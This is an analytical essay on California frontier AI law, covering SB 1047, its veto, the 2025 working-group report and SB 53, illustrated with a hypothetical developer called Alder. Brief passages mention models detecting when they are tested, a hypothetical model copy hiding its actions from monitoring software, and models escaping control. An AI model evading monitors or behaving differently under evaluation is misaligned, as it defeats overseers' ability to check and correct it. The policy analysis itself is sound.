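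Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a developer broke one of its duties before holding it liable for harm. Most of the important duties were duties of reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law. People often claim instead that the bill imposed strict liability, which means liability for harm however careful the defendant was. News summaries may have encouraged this. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), for example, reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm. Suppose a terrorist defeats Alder's safeguards, which are as good as any in the industry, and uses the model to make a nerve agent. Alder would be liable under strict liability, but to decide whether it had taken reasonable care under SB 1047, a court would have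 considered how good Alder's protocol was, whether Alder followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously Alder had investigated the risks.

LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted to add strict liability to the bill, which suggests that the bill did not already include it. The institute argued that developers who pay for all the harm they cause will still build any model whose benefits exceed its costs.

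Some duties applied regardless of care. A developer that missed the 72-hour deadline would have broken the law even if it had tried to meet it. The bar on release is a harder case, because it depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed, not on how carefully the developer had looked for one. On a literal reading, Alder could have tested diligently, missed a danger and released its model unlawfully. A court might well have judged the risk by what Alder could have known at the time, but the bill left this unclear.

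### Duties on operators of computing clusters

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, that can be used to train AI. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the limit performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

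10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

This definition measured the whole cluster and ignored how much of it one customer rented. If Alder took its 25,000 chips from a connected cluster of more than 100,000, the operator had to check it. If Alder rented the same number in a separate data centre that held nothing else, the operator had no duties, the same gap that Executive Order 14110 had left. (The bill also did not specify a numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so on that count about 50,000 chips would have reached the limit.)

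The bill required operators of clusters above the limit to have written procedures for any customer whose use "would be sufficient to train a covered model". Operators had to check the customer's identity, business purpose and any intention to train a covered model. They also had to record the email address and telephone number used to verify the customer, the source of payment, including the account number or cryptocurrency wallet, and the IP addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times. If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator had to validate these details and reassess whether the customer intended to train a covered model before each use. For seven years, the Attorney General could ask to see the records.

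The bill's wording left operators with practical questions. It set no period over which to add up a customer's use, and even a small customer would pass 10^26 FLOP after enough years. It applied "when a customer utilizes" the computing power but required details of the "prospective customer", so it was unclear whether operators had to check customers before the work began.

Operators had to be able to promptly shut down any resources such a customer was using to train or run models, but the section did not specify when they should do so. They did not have to turn anyone away, trace the customer's beneficial owners or report a suspicious customer to the government, all of which Egan and Heim had proposed in some form. An operator that caught a customer lying about its purpose would only have had to keep a record and hand it over if the Attorney General asked. The penalties were also small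 compared with Alder's rent, which would come to $50,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for each later one, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations.

### What the amendments of 2024 changed

The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was considerably stricter.

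| | As introduced in February | As sent to the governor in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million |
| Exemption from the safety duties | For developers who could rule out hazardous capabilities | None |
| Unreasonable risk | No training and no release | No release |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
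| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, supervised by a nine-member board |
| False certification | Perjury | No new crime |
| Cluster operators' prices | Uniform and public | No rule |
| Cluster operators' check | Does the customer intend to deploy a covered model? | Does the customer intend to train one? |

The exemption caused the first large dispute. Developers had to claim it before training, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June, accepted that the timing was confusing. The committee abolished the exemption rather than moving it to a later date, reasoning that a bill treating very large models as inherently risky should not excuse some of them entirely.

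The same committee closed a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt "derivative". It also narrowed an exclusion for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that this exclusion might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have stabbed them without the robot. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from dangerous releases with a prohibition, and made audits compulsory.

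The August amendments mostly loosened the bill. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Fines now required harm or an imminent threat, because critics had worried about enforcement before any harm. Reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance because models can behave unexpectedly. Developers had to record specific tests before release rather than before training, because testing involves trial and error. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division because critics feared excessive overhead, and the pricing rule because startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. According to thezvi, many of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which had offered support if lawmakers amended the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some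 people thought the amendments had weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

But the August version was stricter on disclosure. Earlier versions required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Division, while this one required them to publish redacted copies. thezvi thought that transparency was the main thing the final bill added to existing law, because a developer whose negligence caused a catastrophe could expect to lose in court anyway. That view understates the importance of the bill's bar on release, but SB 1047 had moved some way towards a disclosure law before it reached the governor.

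### The arguments for and against

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote to the governor in support. The Assembly committee made much of the case for the bill. It noted that the duties applied only to developers that could spend $100 million on one training run, and that they broadly matched procedures these companies already claimed to follow. The bill did not require a licence to train a model. The committee also quoted employees of AI companies who had warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". On this view, companies are most likely to break a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive to keep, so a law matters even if every developer behaves well today.

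Supporters also thought the law should come before harm occurred. The committee cited the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which expected regulation to come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. thezvi added that laws written after a catastrophe tend to be worse.

The main opponents included the Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, also opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024) called the duties confusing and infeasible and considered AI safety a matter for the federal government. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* later described the bill as a "moving target" that would have made developers guarantee that their models never caused certain harms, but the final text required no such guarantee.

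A better argument for the opponents is that nobody knew what reasonable care required. In medicine or construction, a court can compare a defendant's conduct with decades of settled practice. Frontier developers had no such practice in 2024, so a company could spend heavily on tests and learn only in court whether the tests were good enough.

The argument was sharpest over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. The final bill required a developer to shut down only copies it controlled, so opponents' complaint that these developers could not comply with the shutdown duty was fair only for the first draft. The bill also placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, which protected small companies that built on open models.

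The bill apparently left the original developer responsible for copies that others fine-tuned with little compute, and the committee itself doubted that this was workable. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model of Alder's size, that much fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^5, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Responsibility would have passed to someone else only at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 million times as much. If Alder published its weights, it would therefore have been responsible for almost everything others did to them.

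(The final text has what looks like a drafting error on this point. It gave the original developer responsibility for a fine-tuned copy if the work took no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a $200 modification was nobody's responsibility. thezvi nevertheless read the bill as leaving cheap modifications with the original developer, which fits its purpose much better.)

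SB 1047 would not have banned open-weight models, but it would probably have stopped some releases. Suppose Alder's model is capable of helping someone design a pathogen, and only its safety training makes it refuse. Alder could perhaps have offered the model through its own servers, where it can block requests and close accounts. Publishing the weights would have been much harder to justify, because someone would soon remove the safety training. Supporters thought this was right, since nobody can recall published weights. Many open-source developers feared that companies would stop publishing even harmless models to avoid the legal risk. Which effect would have been larger depended on how many models had dangerous capabilities, and there was little evidence about that in 2024.

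### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that a California-only law "may well be warranted". He did not mention strict liability, open-weight models, the shutdown duty or audits, which had dominated the debate.

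Newsom's central objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computation, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger, and the state agency could not have fixed this, because the bill gave it no power to cover models that cost less than $100 million. But this is a reason to cover more models, not to exempt the largest ones. The February draft had included models with similar performance regardless of how much computation they used, but lawmakers later removed that clause. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

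He added that a law limited to large models could give the public "a false sense of security". Voters or officials might believe that the bill had dealt with the problem and stop paying attention to other models, but he offered no evidence in his veto message that they would. The same objection applies to any law that covers only part of a danger, including a disclosure law.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored context, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Context matters most for harms such as discrimination in hiring or lending, where a law can put duties on the employer or the bank. But it is a poor guide to the harms in SB 1047, because a person who wants help with a nerve agent can ask the same chatbot that helps others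 with their homework, and is unlikely to declare that purpose. thezvi made the related point that a state cannot enforce limits on use against every user. The complaint also overstated the bill's reach, since a bank that used Alder's model for customer service would have had no duties under the bill.

The remaining objection was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was then preparing. This was his best argument, because lawmakers were writing rules for models that nobody had yet tested. In June the Assembly committee had acknowledged that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computation in the bill's threshold, and that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But in his veto message Newsom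 did not state how much evidence would be enough, or address the parts of the bill meant to keep it up to date, such as the yearly reviews of protocols and thresholds. A government that wants to act before a catastrophe, but only on evidence, needs a way to gather that evidence. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group to advise on how to do this.

Newsom's veto message mentions the cluster operators' duties only once, in a summary of the bill that refers to "those providing the computing power". That sentence closely follows the digest in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written in April. Newsom made no argument against the duties, and none of his objections fits them well, because operators can check their customers without judging what a model can do or which models are dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce's published objections also concentrated on developers.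 California left the customer checks out of its 2025 law without a recorded reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the shutdown duty, the audits and the fines based on computing costs among the most controversial provisions missing from that law, but not the customer checks.

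## The California Report of 2025 and its argument for trust but verify

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three heads of research institutions how California should govern generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They led a working group of 23 people, which published its answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025.

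The working group took no position on any bill. It offered principles for lawmakers to draw on, and its members wrote as individual scholars, not for their institutions. Twenty-four outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, reviewed a March 2025 draft. The group also posted the draft online with a comment form and received more than 60 responses. Universities, companies and civil society organisations each sent at least a quarter of them. The group summarised the responses without names, so readers cannot tell which objections came from AI developers.

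### From the evidence dilemma to disclosure

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The working group treated this as a case of the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety that 96 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership. Early rules may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities or make it too late to prevent the harm.

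Bommasani and colleagues try to ease the dilemma by making the evidence arrive sooner. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers have to make decisions about frontier AI before they have good evidence about its dangers.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence that does exist. Alder knows which tests it ran and how its model did on them, while officials know only what Alder chooses to tell them.
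3. A law can require developers to publish some of this evidence and to report accidents.
4. Developers profit from their models and may describe them too favourably, so independent people must be able to check what they publish.
5. With better evidence, lawmakers can decide whether stricter rules are necessary and what those rules should cover.

"Trust but verify" is the group's name for relying on developers' expertise while checking their claims.

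The group accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with past harm. It reasons that these methods can predict harm before it happens, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This matters for catastrophic risks, because a government that waited for observed harm would act only after a catastrophe.

Events during the group's work gave its argument some support. The Assembly committee had doubted in June 2024 that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, but by April 2025 OpenAI was reporting that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both disclosures came from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Disclosure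 had therefore produced evidence that lawmakers lacked a year earlier. But no California law required the companies to publish this evidence, so a law would mainly prevent them from stopping when their results become embarrassing.

It is harder to be confident that better rules will follow in time. Suppose a safety rule would cost developers $1 billion a year for ten years, and there is a one in ten chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, the rule prevents H billion dollars of harm a year. Adopting the rule now and keeping it for ten years has an expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, of

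0.1 × 10 × H − 10 = H − 10

Alternatively, lawmakers could require disclosure for a year, learn for certain whether the danger is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. Ignoring the cost of disclosure, the expected net benefit is then

0.1 × 9 × (H − 1) = 0.9H − 0.9

Disclosure first is better when H is below 91. But if disclosure has only an even chance of revealing a real danger, the second figure halves, and disclosure first is better only when H is below about 17. If lawmakers could easily repeal a needless rule after the first year, the limit on H would be 10 even with perfect disclosure. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for disclosure first is strong when early rules are hard to undo and weak when disclosures miss dangers or harm comes quickly.

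The working group did not estimate any of these quantities. Like Newsom, it did not say how much evidence would justify a stricter rule.

### How the group would gather and check evidence

The group wants developers to publish more about where they get training data, how they assess and reduce risks, how they protect model weights from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. In a 2024 index that Bommasani helped compile, major developers scored only 31 percent on average for openness about how they reduce risks. When outsiders test a model, the group wants to know how long the testers had, what access they got, who paid them, and whether they could publish freely.

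Most of this information would go to the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. Trade secrets could go only to the government, and details of a security flaw to those who can fix it. The group concedes that transparency can conflict with privacy, security and innovation, but argues that the industry is still so immature that developers could publish much more with little harm to any of these. It also advises lawmakers to ask for facts rather than opinions, because courts are more likely to uphold factual disclosure requirements under the First Amendment.

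The group suggests that services hosting models could report the number of downloads, queries or users to show how people use the models. A developer that has published its weights often cannot count these itself. This is the closest the group comes to proposing a duty on compute providers. It proposes no customer checks like those in SB 1047.

Checking begins with third-party evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish tests by the developer, by contractors it pays, and by people with no commercial tie to it. Independent testers are far more numerous and varied than any company's staff, so they are likely to find different flaws. But many developers' terms of service prohibit such testing, and a tester who finds a flaw can lose access or face a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who test models in good faith. More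 than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in March 2024. Bommasani's group also wants a system for sharing what testers find, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

A safe harbour would help researchers check some of Alder's claims more than others. If Alder reports that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, a researcher with an ordinary account can try to make the model comply. But outsiders would need an auditor with access to the company, or an employee who is willing to speak, to check whether Alder's staff tested an earlier version without safeguards or whether the company keeps the weights secure.

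The group's proposals for whistleblowers address the second possibility. Existing protections generally cover employees who report violations of the law. If Alder releases an untested model in breach of its own safety policy, it may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports the release might have no protection. The group suggests that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to protect contractors, and whether an employee should go first to the company's board or to a government office. Wider protection would uncover more problems, but companies would have to set up more reporting channels.

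Adverse event reporting would collect evidence after release, as existing systems do for vaccine side effects and aircraft incidents. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could choose to report them. The state would start with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports did not obscure serious ones, and would expand the list as it learned more. It would pass reports to agencies that already have authority over the relevant field.

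The group acknowledges that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that someone has to read the reports. A federal system for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. The group thinks such systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. It also suggests that a developer could be exempt from mandatory incident reports if it tests its model thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. This seems unwise, because the most informative incidents are those that thorough testing failed to predict.

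All these duties need a threshold to determine whom they cover. The group compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including training computation), the model's performance in tests, and its effect on society (such as its number of users). A developer learns test results only after training and the number of users only after release, so a law that regulates training cannot easily use either as its threshold.

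Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use training computation only as a first filter, if at all. They also think thresholds based on a company's general size are usually a mistake, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very capable model. SB 53 nevertheless has a revenue test. Above all, they want regulators to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value. SB 1047 would have let the state agency change only the value.

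### What the historical cases support

The group supports its argument with three longer histories and three short ones. In the tobacco case, researchers published strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that emphasised doubt. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits, which they settled in 1998 for $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

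Energy companies behaved similarly. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's internal warming projections were 63 to 83 percent accurate, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an adviser had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

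These histories are a stronger argument for independent verification than for disclosure alone. The cigarette label was a disclosure rule, and the industry weakened it. A company willing to mislead the public can also write a misleading safety report, and a law that only requires the report will not reveal the deception.

But the histories also suggest that verified information may not be enough. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, and the working group notes that the energy companies' internal projections agreed with those of independent academics. Governments already had much of what an independent assessment would have told them, and they still took decades to act. The group argues that stronger third-party assessment could have enabled them to act earlier. That is plausible, because the companies would have found it harder to pretend that the science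 was unsettled, but it is hard to prove.

The third long case is the internet, which was designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that he could not stop, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines. Experts had pointed out the weaknesses long before, but the government dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet was commercial the insecure design was very hard to change. The group concludes that early design choices matter and can be influenced only for a limited time. On this evidence, however, the government should have required a safer design while it still controlled the project, because the weaknesses were already known and a disclosure law would have added little.

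The group's three success stories are all rules on conduct or design, and none of them lets a company choose its own precautions as long as it describes them honestly. Regulators evaluate a pesticide's toxicity and its effects on people and the environment before it comes into use, and they can re-evaluate it later and fine those who misuse it. California's safety rules limit the height of a step to 7.5 inches and require a depth of at least 10 inches. The United States has required seat belts in every new car since 1968, and according to the federal road safety agency, they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades.

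A defender of disclosure can reply that these rules came after people had learned what worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and almost a decade of fact-finding and debate preceded the mandate. Building codes developed through trial and error. Nobody yet knows the equivalent of a 7.5-inch step for a frontier model, so disclosure could be the stage before a good rule. This defence is reasonable and fits the group's argument, but it supports disclosure only as a first stage. Pesticide regulation also shows that a government can evaluate each product before allowing its use, without knowing the right design in advance. Belfield proposed a similar licensing scheme for training runs, though toxicologists have much better tests than AI evaluators do.

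Another weakness in the choice of cases is that none of the six is a rule that delayed a useful technology for little benefit, which is what opponents of SB 1047 feared. The cases therefore cannot show how often early regulation goes wrong.

### Caveats, criticism and "transparency washing"

Bommasani and colleagues qualify their claims. They do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they point out that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They are unsure whether those who expect the most extreme risks are right. They also note that a government can enforce pesticide rules and building codes within its borders, but software crosses borders easily. And while a person can wear a seat belt, they add, no one can opt out of AI's effects on society.

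Some commenters on the draft report thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Others thought the proposals were too vague about what counts as an adverse event and how disclosures would lead to accountability. Several doubted that the state has enough technical expertise to use the information it receives.

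Perhaps the most damaging comments concerned verification. Commenters pointed out that there were few experienced evaluators, no agreed standards for evaluation, and no reliable access to the models. The working group largely agreed, describing methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". It also cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them. Even an honest, independent evaluator could therefore certify a model as safe even if it behaves differently in ordinary use.

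The group kept its own view on many of these points but revised the draft. The final version has stronger criticism of compute thresholds, a discussion of free-speech law, a narrower approach to incident reports and more attention to models that companies use internally.

Some scholars make a more basic objection, that governments and companies can pursue transparency in place of real change, which they call "transparency washing". A company might publish a long safety report and a politician might point to the law that required it, while the product stays as dangerous as before. The group acknowledges that transparency is a means rather than an end and is often insufficient. But it argues that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society put pressure on companies, and that a "concrete plan of action" for using the information can turn it into progress.

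It does not supply such a plan. A law could, for example, require a regulator to set minimum safeguards within six months if two developers report that their models give substantial help with biological weapons. That commitment would answer the criticism much better than a general hope that someone will act. Without one, the outcome depends on whether people who read disclosures usually respond to them, which researchers have studied in other fields for decades.

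### Restaurant grades and the evidence on mandated disclosure

Weil, Graham and Fung write in *Targeting Transparency* that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits that pattern. The best-known evidence that disclosure can work comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County.

In November 1997, a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display grade cards from their latest hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Restaurants were already being inspected, but customers had not seen the results at the door. In their 2003 paper *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used this sudden change as a natural experiment. They combined inspection results and tax records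 for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with hospital admissions data.

They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. The hospital figures mattered because inspectors might have raised scores by grading more generously, which would not have reduced admissions.

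The basic method behind the hospital estimate, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

effect = (change in Los Angeles) − (change in the rest of California)

In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent elsewhere in the state. The full estimate also used other digestive disorders as a comparison. Comparing the two areas works only if both would have followed the same trend without the cards.

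Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards probably did not cause the fall in illness credited to them. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of confirmed illnesses. Shortly before the cards were introduced, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs. Illness was already falling across the region when the cards appeared. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles, but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The original model also produced much the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties when Ho and colleagues treated them as if they had introduced cards in 1998.

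Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, added two earlier years to their analysis and found no evidence of an effect on admissions. The critics have the better argument, because the nearby counties went through the same outbreak, which makes them the most informative comparison.

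Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which may well be correct. But without the hospital result, it is less certain that the higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Inspectors elsewhere have certainly been unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, describes work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, finds serious faults in how cities design and run grading. (Ho later became a senior adviser to the California working group.)

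Other studies suggest that the details of a disclosure rule matter. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their grades online, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that they posted the grades from only 58 percent of inspections. This supports making disclosure compulsory, although in Los Angeles the difference between voluntary and compulsory display had been small, perhaps because restaurants expected display to become compulsory soon. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that putting San Francisco hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9 percent and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

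Disclosure policies in general have a worse record than restaurant grades. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen such policies, from company accounts to school report cards, and concluded that they are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. The information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, go much further. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) traces the failures to the politics of passing such laws, the incentives of the companies that must disclose, and above all the limits of readers. Most people never read the terms they click to accept. *The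 Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises lawmakers to decide which problems need regulation, and then to look for a response that would help.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a scholar's response to the book, objects that the book ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. The book's claim is also too broad to apply directly to frontier AI. Consumers face thousands of disclosures and have little time for any of them, whereas only a few developers would publish safety reports under a law like SB 53, and the important readers are specialists whose job is to study them. But the other two causes of failure could easily apply. A legislature may choose disclosure because it is easier to pass than a rule on conduct, and a company has a strong incentive to write a report that is accurate, long and uninformative.

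### Which conditions for success hold for frontier AI

Disclosure changes behaviour through what the Transparency Policy Project calls an action cycle, in which people use new information in their everyday decisions and companies respond to those decisions. For example, a diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window eats next door, and the owner cleans the kitchen to win the diner back. A review of *Full Disclosure* in The American Prospect lists the conditions the book considers necessary. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the risk, and disclosure must be able to provide that information. People must be able to agree on how to measure performance, and users must be willing and able to make better choices. Political support must also last, because most disclosure systems have serious flaws at first.

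Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Alder knows things about its model that nobody else does, and a law can make it share them. But unlike a restaurant owner, who can find out whether the kitchen is clean, Alder may not know what its model can do. Disclosure cannot reveal a danger the developer hasn't found, which is one reason the California group wanted outside testers.

A restaurant's A grade in Los Angeles came from a standard inspection, but there is much less agreement on how to measure the risks of AI models. Two developers can test whether their models help with biological weapons, using different methods and amounts of effort, and both truthfully report that the risk is acceptable. An official grade would make models easier to compare, but companies might train their models to do well on whatever it measured. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that Leslie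 raised the same worry about grading health insurers.

Frontier AI is least likely to meet the condition about users. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant also avoids the illness, but a bank that avoids Alder's model gains almost no protection from a pathogen that a terrorist designs with it, because the victims of a catastrophe need not be customers. The bank may still worry about its reputation, but it would probably choose a more capable model over a slightly safer one. Bommasani and colleagues hope that public comparison and the fear of lawsuits will start a "race to the top" in safety. That could happen, but they offer no estimate comparable to the 5 percent of revenue that separated an A from a B.

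Pressure on developers would therefore have to come mainly from governments, courts, insurers, investors and the developers' own employees. They are more capable readers of disclosures than ordinary consumers, and some can impose large costs. But if a developer truthfully reports that its model is dangerous, a government can do little unless a law allows it to act. Lasting political support therefore matters too, and the tobacco case is discouraging because a weaker federal law overrode states' attempts at stronger regulation.

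Los Angeles also did more than require disclosure. County inspectors, not the restaurants, decided the grades, and the county had enforced a minimum hygiene standard for years before it issued the first grade card. The equivalent for Alder would be a public inspector who tests the model against an official standard and publishes the result. A law that lets Alder write its own framework and report on its own tests would place considerably more trust in Alder than Los Angeles placed in its restaurants.

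## SB 53: how the disclosure law of 2025 works and why it took that form

SB 53 is a disclosure law, under which Alder writes the framework, runs the tests and reports the results. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The duties described here come from the chaptered text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

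### A year under the law

Suppose Alder begins its training run on 5 January 2026. The law covers the company from that day, because a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. The law gives newly covered companies no grace period, so Alder should already have its framework on its website.

The framework must describe Alder's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and its protection of unreleased weights. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological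 or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Training ends on 9 April, and Alder's engineers start using the model to write the company's software. Alder does not have to announce this, because the duty to publish a report begins only when a company makes a model available to others. Instead, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Alder sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

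Alder must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model on 1 June. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, Alder must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing all this is enough. Alder may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

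Then, in August, a thief copies the weights of Alder's model. A week later, staff discover that a copy of the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software while doing ordinary work. At the end of the month, a customer uses the model to plan a chemical attack that injures 60 people, and the police expect another attack.

- **The theft:** Alder does not have to report it, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.
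- **The deception:** Alder must report it to the Office within 15 days if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Alder makes that judgement first.
- **The attack:** Alder must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, because more people may die, and report to the Office within 15 days.

The 24-hour duty may be narrower than lawmakers intended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote on 11 September that a developer would have to report immediately if, for example, it discovered that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. But the duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and every kind of incident in the definition except deception involves harm that has already happened. On a literal reading, the law would not require Alder to report finding that a customer had made a nerve agent but not yet used it.

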